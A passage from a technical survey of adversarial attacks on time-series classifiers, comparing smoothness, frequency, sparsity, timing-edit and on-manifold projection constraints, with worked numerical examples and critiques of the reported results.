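The smooth attack may sometimes change the true label. As a rough check, Pialla and colleagues assigned each perturbed series the class of its nearest neighbour under DTW. On most of the roughly twenty datasets, the class usually stayed the same. On three, including one of eye movements, all the perturbed series were assigned to a single class. A nearest-neighbour classifier also makes mistakes, so this does not prove that the true labels changed.

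An attack can also smooth δ while constructing it. Han, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Deep learning models for electrocardiograms are susceptible to adversarial attack*, convolved the perturbation with Gaussian kernels, which replaces each change with a weighted average of the changes around it. Even a short kernel with weights ¼, ½ and ¼ reduces a sawtooth that alternates between −0.1 and 0.1 to zeros, since −0.1/4 + 0.1/2 − 0.1/4 = 0, so a sawtooth no longer helps the attack. The same kernel leaves a constant shift unchanged.

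### Limits on frequency content

Gu, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks for Time Series Classification with Local Perturbations*, took the opposite approach and removed the slow part of the perturbation. Their attack, SFAttack, first finds a shapelet for each class, meaning the stretch of a series that best separates that class from the others. It splits the gradient g into the part inside the shapelet and the part outside, and steps in the direction

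$$p = \frac{g_{\text{in}}}{\|g_{\text{in}}\|_2} + 0.1 \times \frac{g_{\text{out}}}{\|g_{\text{out}}\|_2}.$$

Next, it writes p as a sum of cosine waves from slow to fast (a discrete cosine transform), sets the slowest quarter of these waves to zero, and rescales the rest to the original ℓ2 norm. The attack is only moderately local because the shapelet length ratio is 0.5, or half the series.

Across three UCR datasets and three classifiers, SFAttack succeeded on about 83% of series on average, similar to the best of six other attacks, and Gu and colleagues report that its perturbations were about 17.4% smaller in the ℓ2 norm. Compared with the baseline with the smallest perturbations in each test, the reduction ranged from 6% to 23%. Replacing the shapelets with randomly chosen segments raised the ℓ2 norm on heartbeats from 13.25 to 15.28. Removing the cosine filter raised the low-frequency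 part from 2.41 to 5.39. Both changes moved the success rate by less than one percentage point.

All the attacks used ε = 0.25, but that does not make their budgets equal, because some of the baselines apply ε to the ℓ∞ norm and others, like SFAttack, to the ℓ2 norm. The reported norms fit neither definition. FGSM has an ℓ2 norm of 15.82 in one heartbeat test, and a series would need about 4,000 values, each changed by 0.25, to reach that. The figures must be on some other scale, perhaps a total over several series. The 17.4% is meaningful only if that scale was the same for every attack.

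Pialla and colleagues regard fast oscillation as conspicuous, while Gu and colleagues say that slow changes are easier to see, but they are describing different perturbations. Gu and colleagues object to the square waves that FGSM produces, in which a run of neighbouring points all move up by ε and the next run moves down. The abrupt jumps between runs make these waves easy to see. A gradual drift is also low-frequency but has no such jumps. Pialla and colleagues object to sawtooth patterns at or near full amplitude, whereas SFAttack's oscillations vary in height and nearly vanish outside the shapelet.

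The visibility of an oscillation also depends on how rough the signal already is. The autoregressive series from the earlier example, with correlation φ between neighbours, has an average roughness s of 6 − 8φ + 2φ². A sawtooth of amplitude a adds (4a)² at every step it covers, which gives the following averages:

| Correlation φ | No perturbation | ±0.1 everywhere | ±0.02 everywhere | ±0.1 on a tenth of the series |
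|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.040 | 0.200 | 0.047 | 0.056 |
| 0.9 | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| 0 | 6.00 | 6.16 | 6.01 | 6.02 |

On the smoothest series, a full sawtooth makes the signal five times as rough. Cutting the sawtooth's amplitude to a fifth or confining it to a tenth of the series removes most of this increase, although the perturbed tenth is still five times as rough as its surroundings. On a series with no correlation between points, the full sawtooth adds less than 3% to the roughness. The same high-frequency perturbation could therefore pass unnoticed in a noisy sound recording but stand out on a smooth spectrograph. Both papers base their claims about human vision on plotted examples, and scoring SFAttack by its low-frequency content favors it because its filter removes high frequencies.

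High frequencies have another weakness, which is that a defender can filter them out. Coda, Clymer and colleagues (2022), in *Universal Fourier Attack for Time Series*, designed an attack to survive this by matching its spectrum to the data. It learns one perturbation v for all inputs and penalises any frequency whose strength more than doubles:

$$\sum_i \mathrm{ReLU}\big(|\mathrm{FFT}(x_i + v)| - 2\,|\mathrm{FFT}(x_i)|\big).$$

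FFT is the Fourier transform, which gives the strength and timing of each frequency. ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0. A later phase of training compares the strengths on a logarithmic scale so that weak frequencies count too.

Coda and colleagues tested the matched attack on one-second speech commands and on electrical noise from household devices. They gave the attacks different sizes so that all succeeded about equally often without heavy filtering, at roughly 40% on speech. When the classifier removed everything above 500 Hz, the matched attack still succeeded at least 32% of the time, while the others, including FGSM, fell below 20%. In a separate comparison, all attacks had the same signal-to-noise ratio of 10 decibels, which means the perturbation has a tenth of the signal's power. On a z-normalised series, that is a typical change of 0.32 standard deviations. They also tried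 detectors that compare the classifier's output before and after a transformation such as MP3 compression. These scored 0.52 to 0.60 against the matched attack and 0.65 to 0.95 against the others, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect detection.

These signals have at least 16,000 samples, and the method may work less well on a heartbeat with 96 values and only 49 frequencies to match. The penalty also does not account for how the frequencies line up in time. A single spike and a burst of static can have nearly the same spectrum, so a perturbation could spread out the main spike of a heartbeat without raising the strength of any frequency.

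Frequency methods have since spread to forecasting. *Fre-CW* (2025) adds a frequency-domain loss to Carlini and Wagner's attack to push a forecast towards a chosen target, and reports stronger and stealthier attacks on mainstream forecasting models. The attack uses an ordinary Fourier transform, so it needs regularly sampled series.

### Limits on summary statistics

Belkhouja and Doppa replace the limit on δ with limits on how far summary statistics of the series may move. Their attack, TSA-STAT, requires

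$$\|S_i(x') - S_i(x)\|_\infty \le \varepsilon_i \quad \text{for every statistic } S_i,$$

where the norm takes the largest difference over the channels. The statistics are the mean, the standard deviation, the root mean square, and either skewness (how lopsided the values are) or kurtosis (how heavy their extremes are). There is no simple way to project onto this set, so the attack adds the differences to its loss as a penalty. Instead of adding δ directly, it optimises the coefficients of a polynomial, x′ = a₀ + a₁x + a₂x², with separate coefficients for each time step. For a single series this reaches nothing new, since any x′ equals x plus some δ. It does matter when one set of coefficients has to work on many series, because the change can then depend on the input.

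These limits are very loose. The square of the root mean square is the square of the mean plus the square of the standard deviation, so the four statistics amount to only three separate conditions, on a series that may have 166 values. None of them depends on the order of the values, so a heartbeat recording could be shuffled into noise and still satisfy them all. Belkhouja and Doppa's initial list included autocorrelation, which does depend on order, but their final sets leave it out.

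The TSA-STAT experiments covered targeted attacks on nine datasets. On two datasets of human movement, most attacks produced the intended label at least 70% of the time, and on the chlorine data TSA-STAT did about as well as FGSM. Attacks built on a convolutional network also produced the intended label in an LSTM, with success rates ranging from 5.7% on pen trajectories to 89% on simulated shapes. FGSM and PGD used values of ε below 0.4, while TSA-STAT had no limit in any norm, so the methods were not compared under the same perturbation budget. The paper's evidence for realism is a set of two-dimensional maps in which TSA-STAT's examples lie at least as close to the originals as PGD's. The paper also derives a robustness certificate from the statistics that TSA-STAT uses.

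### Changing only a few values

Ding and colleagues found that an ℓ2 limit tight enough to evade their detector made attacks on gesture data much weaker. Their own attack, BlackTreeS, changes fewer values instead:

$$\min_\delta \; L(\theta, x+\delta, \tilde{y}) + \lambda \|\delta\|_0 \quad \text{such that} \quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon,$$

where ỹ is the label the attacker wants. This is a black-box attack. To find the positions that matter most, BlackTreeS nudges a whole region of the series, records how much the output moves, keeps the most influential regions, splits each into four and repeats until it reaches single positions. It then estimates the gradient at each of these separately, and stops after changing at most 100 positions.

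With ε = 0.3, BlackTreeS reached the intended label for 57.5% of gesture series, averaged over five classifiers, compared with 52.3% for AutoZOOM, the strongest other black-box attack. The detector, an autoencoder that compresses and rebuilds each series and flags those it rebuilds badly, caught 14.3% of BlackTreeS's examples and 91.8% of AutoZOOM's. Every method had the same ℓ∞ budget, but BlackTreeS also limited the number of changes, so it did better under a stricter constraint.

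The differences in success rate are small, since the test set has only 88 series. Against the LSTM, BlackTreeS succeeded on 24 series (27.3%) and AutoZOOM on 17 (19.3%). PGD averaged only 41.6% despite having full access to the gradients, which suggests a weak setup, because an attacker who knows more should do at least as well as one who knows less. The difference in detection is much larger, and it held up on the two other datasets, where the detector caught about a fifth of BlackTreeS's examples.

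Both the choice of positions and their number mattered. With the same number of randomly chosen positions, success on the gesture data fell to 27.5% and detection rose to 49.8%.

In the autoregressive model with φ = 0.99, a single isolated change of 0.3 adds about 9 to the squared Mahalanobis distance. For unperturbed series, this squared distance averages 100 and varies by about 14, so a detector that sums over the whole series would struggle to notice one such change, while ten of them would add 90. A person might still notice a single change. Pialla and colleagues argue that attacks on a single value are very noticeable in a time series because only an extreme value changes the classifier's answer. An autoencoder's output is not enough to determine whether a few small spikes look natural.

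### Changing the timing

In dynamic time warping, an alignment of two series starts by matching the first values with each other and ends by matching the last. In between, it moves forward one step at a time in either series or in both, and never goes back. The DTW distance is the cost of the cheapest alignment, which a table of partial costs D gives:

$$D(i,j) = (x_i - y_j)^2 + \min\{D(i-1,j),\; D(i,j-1),\; D(i-1,j-1)\}, \qquad \mathrm{DTW}(x,y) = \sqrt{D(T,T)}.$$

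For the five-value series with one peak and its copy delayed by one step, the cheapest alignment uses the first original value twice and the last delayed value twice:

| Position in the original | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original value | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Position in the delayed copy | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Delayed value | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
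| Difference | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |

The one mismatch accounts for the DTW distance of 0.05 given earlier. The ordinary ℓ2 distance is about 1.01.

An attacker who limits the dynamic time warping (DTW) distance has to recompute the best alignment whenever the series changes. In *Dynamic Time Warping based Adversarial Framework for Time-Series Domain*, Belkhouja, Yan and Doppa (2022) use random alignment paths instead. The distance measured along any fixed path is at least the DTW distance, so limiting it also limits the DTW distance, and different paths lead to different adversarial examples. They report that the attack fooled networks on a range of real-world benchmarks. Gu and colleagues later used DTW distance only to measure how similar the perturbed series were to the originals.

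Tamura, Iwana and Lee (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks on Online Handwriting using Salience-based Temporal Editing*, avoid sawteeth by deleting and inserting time steps instead of adding noise. Their data are pen positions recorded as someone writes a character. In each round, the attack deletes the time step that contributes most to the correct label and inserts a new point halfway between two neighbours that contribute least, so the length stays the same. The attack stops when the label changes or it reaches a maximum number of edits.

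They compared it with seven attacks that add noise. The table shows the classifier's percentage accuracy after each attack, so lower numbers are better for the attacker. The white-box columns are for the convolutional network used to build the examples, and the transfer columns are for a transformer that received the same examples once and gave the attacker no feedback.

| Characters | White-box, Carlini and Wagner's attack | White-box, editing | Transfer, best noise attack | Transfer, editing |
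|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0.7 | 25.5 | 83.3 | 68.8 |
| Capital letters | 4.1 | 15.0 | 75.9 | 65.0 |
| Lower-case letters | 6.0 | 18.4 | 73.4 | 62.0 |
| Chinese characters | 0.7 | 29.2 | 90.4 | 47.9 |

Editing was weaker than the noise attacks against the network used to build the examples, but considerably stronger against the transformer. The budgets are not comparable, because most of the noise attacks could move each coordinate by at most 0.1 (0.03 for Chinese) on a scale from −1 to 1, while editing was limited only in its number of rounds.

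To measure realism, Tamura and colleagues drew each character as a small image and compared it with the original, using a structural similarity score that is 1 for identical images. Editing scored 0.75 to 0.81 on the digits and letters, and most noise attacks scored roughly 0.5 to 0.6. This test favours editing, because inserting a point halfway along a straight segment leaves the drawing unchanged. However, a system that checks timing could notice that repeated insertions in one place make the pen seem to slow down and repeated deletions make it seem to leap. Tamura and colleagues leave tests with human viewers to future work.

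On a very short series, a single edit can remove the feature that defines the class. If the attack deletes the peak from (0.10, 0.30, 0.95, 0.20, 0.15) and inserts a point between the last two values, the result is (0.10, 0.30, 0.20, 0.175, 0.15), which is smooth and keeps four of the five original values. The handwriting samples have about 50 points per letter or digit, so losing one usually matters less, although some characters changed label after a single round.

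## Gradient attacks that project back towards real samples

The attacks described so far limit a perturbation with hand-written rules, such as a budget, a smoothness penalty or a list of statistics. Another approach is to estimate from real samples which series could occur. The attacker then moves the input along the loss gradient and replaces the result with the closest series that could occur.

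### PGD with any allowed set

PGD does not need a box. For any set C of allowed inputs, each step is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_C\big(x^t + \alpha\, g^t\big), \qquad \Pi_C(w) = \arg\min_{z \in C} \|w - z\|_2,$$

where g is the gradient of the loss, or its sign, and Π_C is the projection onto C. Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning Perturbation Sets for Robust Machine Learning*, use the same general form: the attacker maximises the loss over a set S(x), which contains every input that should count as equivalent to x.

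The shape of C determines how hard the projection is. For a box, the attacker clips each value. For an ℓ2 ball, they shorten the perturbation until its length is ε, and for a flat plane, they multiply by a matrix. For a curved surface, they usually have to search for the closest point at every step, and several points may be equally close. For example, every point on a circle is the same distance from its centre.

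"Close to real samples" can mean close to the one sample under attack, which a budget measures, or close to the manifold of real data as a whole. Adding a faint sawtooth to a heartbeat keeps it close to the original but moves it off the manifold. Another patient's heartbeat may be far from the original even though it is on the manifold. Which kind of closeness matters depends on whether anyone can compare the result with the original. Many attacks impose both conditions, so C is the intersection of a budget set and an estimated manifold.

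### A two-value example

Suppose a series has two values, and the real samples are (0.2, 0.2), (0.5, 0.5) and (0.8, 0.8). All three lie on the line where the two values are equal, so the attacker uses that line as the manifold. Projecting a point onto it means replacing both values with their mean.

The attack starts at (0.5, 0.5) with a budget box of 0.2. The classifier computes the score 5x₁ − x₂ and labels a series "high" if the score is above 2.4 and "low" otherwise. The starting point has a score of 2.0, so its label is "low". The gradient of the score is (5, −1) everywhere.

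| Step | Lands at | Label there | After projection | Label there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the start, 0.2 × sign of the gradient | (0.70, 0.30) | high | (0.50, 0.50) | low |
| From the start, 0.04 × gradient | (0.70, 0.46) | high | (0.58, 0.58) | low |
| From (0.58, 0.58), 0.04 × gradient | (0.78, 0.54) | high | (0.66, 0.66) | high |

Both steps from the start stay inside the box, so a box attack succeeds immediately. On the line, repeating the sign step never makes progress because the step is perpendicular to the line. Taking the sign is the best choice for a box, where each value can move independently, but it discards the sizes of the gradient's entries. Those sizes matter here because raising both values together raises the score. With the full gradient, the attack succeeds on its second step.

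An attack that stays on the line also needs a larger ε to change the label, just above 0.10 compared with just above 0.067 for a box attack.

The line is a guess at which points could occur, since three samples do not prove that (0.58, 0.58) could. Allowing only the recorded samples would be safer, but the closest one to (0.70, 0.46) is the starting point, so the projection would return the attack to where it began. The line also extends far beyond the data, past (5, 5), so the attacker still has to limit the distance along it.

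### When moving along the data changes the class

The attack on the line ended at (0.66, 0.66) with the label "high", which may be correct. If real series are "high" from 0.63 upwards, the classifier is right at that point. Its own boundary is at 0.60, so it mislabels only the points on the line between 0.60 and 0.63.

In *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) require an on-manifold adversarial example to fool the classifier while the original label remains the most probable one under the true data distribution. They argue that such examples are ordinary classification errors that a large enough test set would contain. In their image experiments, more training data reduced both the test error and the success rate of on-manifold attacks, but barely changed the success rate of ordinary PGD.

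Nobody knows the true distribution of heartbeats, so an attacker has to approximate this condition. Attackers usually model each class separately, hoping that a model of normal heartbeats produces only normal heartbeats. A plane fitted to normal heartbeats does not guarantee this, because it extends without limit and can reach the region of infarctions. A smooth rise after the main spike marks an infarction, and a projection designed to remove jitter would leave that rise in place. Projection can therefore make a perturbed series more realistic but less likely to keep its true label.

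### Clipping, penalties and changes of variables

Clipping is easy to add to any optimiser, but it works badly with momentum. An optimiser with momentum moves along a running sum of past gradients, such as v ← 0.9v + g. Clipping changes the input but not v. Suppose a value sits at its upper limit while the gradient points upwards with size 1 for ten steps. The running sum grows from 0 to 6.5 although the value is not moving. If the gradient then reverses to −1, v stays positive for four more steps, so the value leaves its limit on the fifth step instead of the first, as it would without momentum. Any other projection that leaves v unchanged causes the same problem.

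Some attacks instead leave the variable unbounded and clip only the copy that goes into the classifier. Once the variable passes its limit, small changes to it don't affect the clipped copy, so its gradient is zero and it can get stuck.

A penalty subtracts a multiple of the violation from the attacker's objective. In the two-value example, the attacker could maximise

$$5x_1 - x_2 - \lambda (x_1 - x_2)^2.$$

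At the best trade-off, the two values differ by 1.5/λ, which is 0.15 for λ = 10 and 0.015 for λ = 100. The result approaches the line as λ grows but never reaches it, and a very large λ makes the search slow or unstable. With a penalty, the attacker only needs to measure the violation, not find the closest allowed point, which is why Belkhouja and Doppa used one for their limits on summary statistics.

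A change of variables makes it impossible to violate the constraints. To keep a value between 0 and 1, the attacker writes it as x = ½(tanh w + 1) and optimises w, which can be any number. To stay on the line where two values are equal, they write x = (s, s) and optimise s. Momentum then works normally because no projection alters the optimiser's steps. However, tanh flattens near its limits, so the gradient with respect to w becomes very small there. It can also be hard to express a perturbation budget in the new variables.

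### Two constraints at once

An attack constrained to both a box and a manifold has to project to the closest point that lies in both. Projecting onto each set once may not reach a point in both, because the second projection can move the point out of the first set.

Suppose that in real series the second value is always half the first. The attack starts at (0.4, 0.2) with ε = 0.1, and a step along the line takes it to (0.6, 0.3). Clipping to the box gives (0.5, 0.3), which is off the line. Projecting that onto the line gives (0.52, 0.26), which is outside the box. The closest point that satisfies both constraints is (0.5, 0.25). Repeating the two projections approaches this point, reaching (0.5008, 0.2504) after three rounds. For boxes, planes and other convex sets, repeating the projections always leads towards a shared point if one exists, though not always the closest one. For curved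 sets that aren't convex, it may not lead to a shared point at all.

Some pairs of sets allow an exact projection. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (Croce and Hein, 2020) projects onto the overlap of a box and a hyperplane, a flat set defined by one linear equation, in about the time it takes to sort the input's values. Croce and Hein contrast this with DeepFool, an earlier attack that projects onto the hyperplane and then clips the result to the box. In both attacks the hyperplane approximates the classifier's decision boundary, but the same calculation would work for the mean of a z-normalised window, since requiring a mean of 0 is also a single linear equation. It would not cover the standard deviation of 1, which defines a curved set. Nor would it cover a data manifold, since even confining a 96-value heartbeat to ten directions takes 86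 equations.

If the plane passes through the original sample, an ℓ2 budget does not conflict with staying in the plane, because shortening a perturbation that lies in the plane keeps it there. *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples* (Xiao, Yang and colleagues, 2022) uses an ℓ2 budget for this reason. Clipping values to a fixed range can still push a sample off the plane. The attack in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel, 2021) has this problem, since it also keeps perturbations in a plane but ends each step by clipping pixels to between 0 and 1.

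### Wasserstein PGD on heartbeats

Wang, Xiong and Lou (2023), in *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples on Univariant Time Series Data*, ran PGD on ECGs with a set based on the Wasserstein distance. This distance treats a series as material spread along the time axis, with each value giving the amount at that time step. It is the least work that turns one series into the other, where work is the amount of material times the number of steps it moves. Finding the cheapest plan usually requires an optimisation of its own, but in one dimension there is a formula:

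$$W(u, v) = \sum_{i=1}^{T} \Big| \sum_{j \le i} u_j - \sum_{j \le i} v_j \Big|.$$

The inner sums are running totals. If the running totals differ by 0.2 after the second time step, then 0.2 units have to move across that point. The totals run along time, so the distance depends on the order of the values. A Wasserstein distance between histograms of the values would be zero for a heartbeat and a shuffled copy of it, because both contain the same values.

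The table applies the formula to four changes of the earlier five-value series, (0.10, 0.30, 0.95, 0.20, 0.15).

| Change | ℓ2 norm | Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|---|
| Delay by one step | 1.01 | 1.20 |
| Set every value to zero | 1.03 | 5.10 |
| Raise every value by 0.1 | 0.22 | 1.50 |
| Sawtooth of ±0.1 | 0.22 | 0.30 |

The ℓ2 norm is nearly the same for delaying the series as for erasing it, while the Wasserstein distance is over four times as large for erasing it. But the Wasserstein distance is smallest for the sawtooth, because the material only has to move to the next time step. Over 100 steps, the distance is 5 for the sawtooth and 505 for the constant shift. The Mahalanobis distance for a smooth series was larger for the sawtooth than for the constant shift. A Wasserstein limit therefore permits small delays but does little to prevent jitter.

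The formula also gives odd results when a perturbation changes the total, because moving mass between time steps cannot then turn one series into the other. It gives 0.1 for raising only the last of 96 values by 0.1, but 9.6 for raising only the first by the same amount. Negative values, which ECGs contain, are not a problem in themselves because the formula uses only the differences between the series.

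Each iteration of the attack takes a step along the loss gradient, then clips the result to limit how far each value can move from the original. If the Wasserstein distance is still too large, the attack reduces it by gradient descent for up to a fixed number of steps. Wang and colleagues note that this may find a point inside the Wasserstein ball that isn't the closest one. They added the clipping because projecting directly was slow and often led to poor solutions.

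Since the Wasserstein step comes last, it can push a series back out of the box. For example, the perturbation (0.10, 0.10, −0.10) fits a box of 0.10, but its running totals of 0.10, 0.20 and 0.10 add up to a Wasserstein distance of 0.40, which exceeds a limit of 0.30. The gradient of the distance is (3, 2, 1), so one step of size 0.01 against it gives (0.07, 0.08, −0.11). This lowers the distance to 0.26, within the limit, but the third value has now changed by 0.11, which is outside the box.

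Wang and colleagues tested the attack on ECG datasets from the UCR archive, against four types of neural network. The highest success rates were 100% on ECG5000, 74% on ECGFiveDays and 62% on ECG200, the set of normal and infarction heartbeats. ECG5000 has five overlapping classes, and any wrong label counted as a success. The other two datasets have two classes each.

On the two-class datasets, the success rate rose as the limits widened, then levelled off or fell. Wider limits allow every solution that narrower ones do, so the fall must come from the search. Wang and colleagues give the same explanation. Clipping before the Wasserstein projection generally raised the success rate.

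The evidence for realism consists of plotted examples. In one plot, two perturbed heartbeats are both at a Wasserstein distance of 0.99 from the original, but the one made with clipping is much harder to distinguish from the original. The Wasserstein limit alone was therefore not enough to hide the change. The scale of these distances is also unclear. Wang and colleagues mention examples at a distance of 0.01 whose largest change to a single value is 0.2, but their formula would give such examples a distance of at least 0.2. The experiments must have rescaled either the series or the distance.

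### Allowed sets estimated from data

The Wasserstein ball still surrounds a single sample, and its shape does not depend on other heartbeats. Several methods instead use other samples to estimate the shape of the allowed set.

The simplest uses nearest neighbours. Stutz and colleagues took the 50 training images closest to an image x, subtracted x from each, and allowed any combination of these 50 differences. If N is the matrix with the differences as its columns, and they are independent, the projection is

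$$\Pi(w) = x + N (N^\top N)^{-1} N^\top (w - x).$$

The two-value example uses the same method with two neighbours. Their differences from (0.5, 0.5) are (−0.3, −0.3) and (0.3, 0.3), which lie on the same line, so only one is needed. Stutz and colleagues used the projection to measure how far ordinary attacks moved samples away from the data, not to build an attack.

The number of neighbours needs to be chosen carefully for short series. The images had 784 pixels, so the differences from 50 neighbours spanned a small part of the space. On a series with 24 values, 50 neighbours would normally span the whole space, and the projection would change nothing. On a 96-value heartbeat, the projection would remove at most about half of the directions. On GunPoint, the 50 nearest neighbours would be the entire training set, including both classes.

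Xiao and colleagues used a single plane orientation for each class. They computed the covariance matrix of the class's training images and kept the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues, the directions in which those images vary most. The attack can only add combinations of these directions. For the smooth autoregressive series with a correlation of 0.99, the leading eigenvector is close to a constant shift and the last one is close to a sawtooth. Keeping the first ten would allow nearly all of the shift and remove nearly all of the sawtooth, whereas the Mahalanobis distance penalizes unusual directions without forbidding them.

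Using one plane orientation for a whole class suits data that vary in amplitude, but not data that vary in timing. Shifting a spike slightly earlier is roughly the same as adding a small multiple of the curve's slope, but adding a large multiple creates a bump on one side and a dip on the other instead of shifting the spike further. The plane's directions also depend on where the spike is, so each heartbeat needs its own plane.

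Shamir and colleagues obtained such local planes from an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image to a short code and rebuilds it. They nudged each number in the code, decoded the result, and recorded how the image changed. These changes span a plane that touches the estimated manifold near that image. The codes had 16 numbers for handwritten digits, 128 for CIFAR-10 photographs and 3,584 for large ImageNet photographs.

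A step along a tangent plane still drifts away from a curved manifold. In *On-Manifold Projected Gradient Descent*, Mahler, Berry and colleagues (2023) correct this drift after every step. Their attack locates the input on the manifold and estimates the tangent plane there from the smoothest directions of variation across the whole dataset. It then projects the loss gradient onto that plane, takes a step, and returns the result to the manifold with what they call the Nyström projection. If the classifier still gives the right label, the attack repeats from the new point.

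The Nyström projection has the form

$$\Pi(x) = \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} c_\ell\, \varphi_\ell(x).$$

Each φ is a smooth function over the data. Its value at a new point is a weighted combination of its values at the training samples, with closer samples counting more. The vectors c turn these values back into pixels. A small L gives a smoother surface that filters out noise in the samples. In a demonstration with noisy points around a circle, applying the projection once or twice moved points from across the plane onto the circle. Mahler and colleagues observed that the projection lands close to the nearest point on the manifold, but they did not prove this.

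Mahler and colleagues demonstrated the attack on computer-generated pictures of vehicles, using a classifier trained on views from 10 to 30 degrees above the horizon. Starting from a pickup truck seen from 30 degrees, the attack reached a view from about 39 degrees, which the classifier misclassified. In a second example, the attack revealed that a reflection on the side of a car made the classifier call it a box truck. These mistakes are easy to interpret, but the study reports no success rate and sets no limit on the distance from the original. The researchers also had pictures at every degree of rotation and elevation, and such complete coverage would be hard to achieve with heartbeats. They say that the method needs more work before it suits real datasets, where classes rarely vary so continuously.

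Generative models use a change of variables instead. An encoder turns the sample into a code z, and the attack changes the code and decodes it:

$$\max_{\|\zeta\|_\infty \le \eta} L\big(f(\mathrm{dec}(z + \zeta)),\, y\big).$$

Every result comes from the decoder, so it can only be as realistic as the decoder's outputs. Stutz and colleagues trained one model per class, with ten numbers in each code, and used η = 0.3. The attack made changes such as removing the tail of a handwritten 8 or the collar of a pullover, but many of the results on photographs of faces were not convincing. Limiting the change to the code also does not set a fixed limit on the change to the input, because a small change to the code can have a large effect.

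All of these methods learn what samples look like. Wong and Kolter's method learns what changes look like. It needs pairs of recordings, one of which is a perturbed version of the other, and trains a generator g that turns an original x and a short code z into a perturbed version. The allowed set is then

$$S(x) = \{\, g(z, x) : \|z\| \le \varepsilon \,\}.$$

Two proposed tests use held-out pairs to evaluate the set. One checks whether the set contains something close to the real perturbed version, and the other whether random draws from the set are likely to produce that version. A conditional variational autoencoder, a type of generative model, provably meets both conditions if it trains well enough. For scenes photographed under different lighting, the closest match in the set had an error of 0.006, while random draws had an average error of 0.049.

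The test for a close match cannot detect a set that is too large, since a set of all possible inputs would pass it perfectly. The likelihood test is better at detecting this, because real changes are rare in a set full of unrealistic ones. Wong and Kolter worked only with images, but suitable pairs could exist for time series, such as the same heartbeat from two electrodes or the same gesture from two wristbands. A set built from such pairs would describe real differences between sensors without anyone having to write a formula for them.

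*Adversarial Robustness in Financial Machine Learning* (Baviskar, December 2025) describes a much simpler method, an optional "plausibility projector" for tables of credit data. It clamps each feature to its valid range and blocks changes to fixed categories. PGD with ε = 0.05 reduced the chance that the model ranks a defaulter above a non-defaulter from 73.5% to 65.8%, but the paper does not compare results with and without the projector. Baviskar acknowledges that the constraints mostly treat features separately and do not keep a payment history consistent over time. Time series would need joint constraints that enforce this consistency.

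### Image experiments on leaving the manifold

The experiments with neighbours, eigenvectors, tangent planes and generative models all used images. Attacks on human movement that project back onto natural motion are closer to the time-series case.

In the image experiments, ordinary attacks left the manifold almost at right angles. Stutz and colleagues checked this on letters they generated by rotating, stretching and moving characters from 1,000 fonts, so they knew the manifold exactly. Projecting PGD's examples back onto it almost always gave the original image, like the step to (0.70, 0.30) in the two-value example. The nearest-neighbour method gave similar results on real handwriting.

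This does not necessarily mean that networks are especially weak off the manifold, because a random perturbation would also leave it at a steep angle. Most directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular to a low-dimensional plane. Shamir and colleagues calculated that a random perturbation of n values is about √(n/k) times as long as its component in a k-dimensional plane. By Godfrey and colleagues' formula, an ℓ2 budget has to grow by the same factor when an attack may only use k random directions. The table compares this factor with how much further PGD had to move an image when Shamir and colleagues restricted the attack to the local plane.

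| Images | Values n | Directions k | √(n/k) | Measured increase in distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 784 | 16 | 7.0 | 3.6 times |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 128 | 4.9 | 6.2 times |
| ImageNet | 150,528 | 3,584 | 6.5 | 5.7 times |

Keeping the attack in the plane increased the distance by roughly as much as a random plane would. On the digits, the increase was only about half that. When the attack could use only directions outside the plane, the distance was almost the same as with no constraint.

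The measured increases are rough. The attack in the plane took steps ten times as large as those of the unconstrained attack and stopped as soon as the label changed. On CIFAR-10, each step had a length of 1.2 and the average final distance was 1.87, so the attack may often have overshot. The autoencoder was also imprecise, as its copies of the CIFAR-10 images were on average 7.88 away from the originals, more than four times the length of the perturbations under study.

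Xiao and colleagues found that directions along the data manifold can be more damaging than directions off it. They used an ℓ2 budget to attack a CIFAR-10 network that classified 92% of unperturbed images correctly. Its accuracy fell to 12% when the attack used only the 500 leading eigenvectors, to 22% with only the last 500, and to about 5% with all 3,072. This is compatible with the results of Shamir and colleagues, because the comparison used equal numbers of directions and there are far more directions off the manifold than on it.

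For a heartbeat with 96 values (n) that varies in ten ways (k), √(n/k) is only 3.1, so projection might weaken an attack on it less than on these images. But that estimate assumes the classifier is about equally sensitive in every direction. Projection would weaken the attack much more if the classifier relied on the low-variance directions of a smooth series, because the attack would have to avoid them.

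### Why a smaller set cannot help an ideal attack

Papers on realistic attacks sometimes report that adding a constraint raised the success rate. An ideal attack, which finds a label change whenever the allowed set contains one, could not behave this way. If A is a subset of B, then

$$\max_{x' \in A} L(f(x'), y) \;\le\; \max_{x' \in B} L(f(x'), y),$$

and any input in A that changes the label is also in B. The eigenvector experiment follows this rule, since the attack with all 3,072 directions did the most damage. When a constrained attack beats a box attack, the cause has to be a larger radius, a better search or a different measure of success.

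When the constraint applies to a latent code instead of the input, differences in attack strength are probably due to the radius. On CIFAR-10, ordinary PGD reduced an undefended network's accuracy to 5.4%, while Xiao and colleagues' generative version reduced it to 3.4%. However, the generative attack did not have the same per-pixel limit, and they acknowledge that its images can be far from the originals. On handwritten digits PGD was stronger, with accuracy falling to 3.9% compared with 10.7% for the generative attack. Neither comparison isolates the effect of realism.

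Wang and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by setting the radius of the box for ordinary PGD to the largest change to any value among their Wasserstein examples. The box contained every Wasserstein example, yet Wasserstein PGD still had the higher success rate in most settings. A perfect search of the box would have succeeded at least as often, so the difference must come from how the two attacks search. The box attack may have used unsuitable step sizes or too few restarts, or the extra projection in Wasserstein PGD may have steered its search away from poor solutions.

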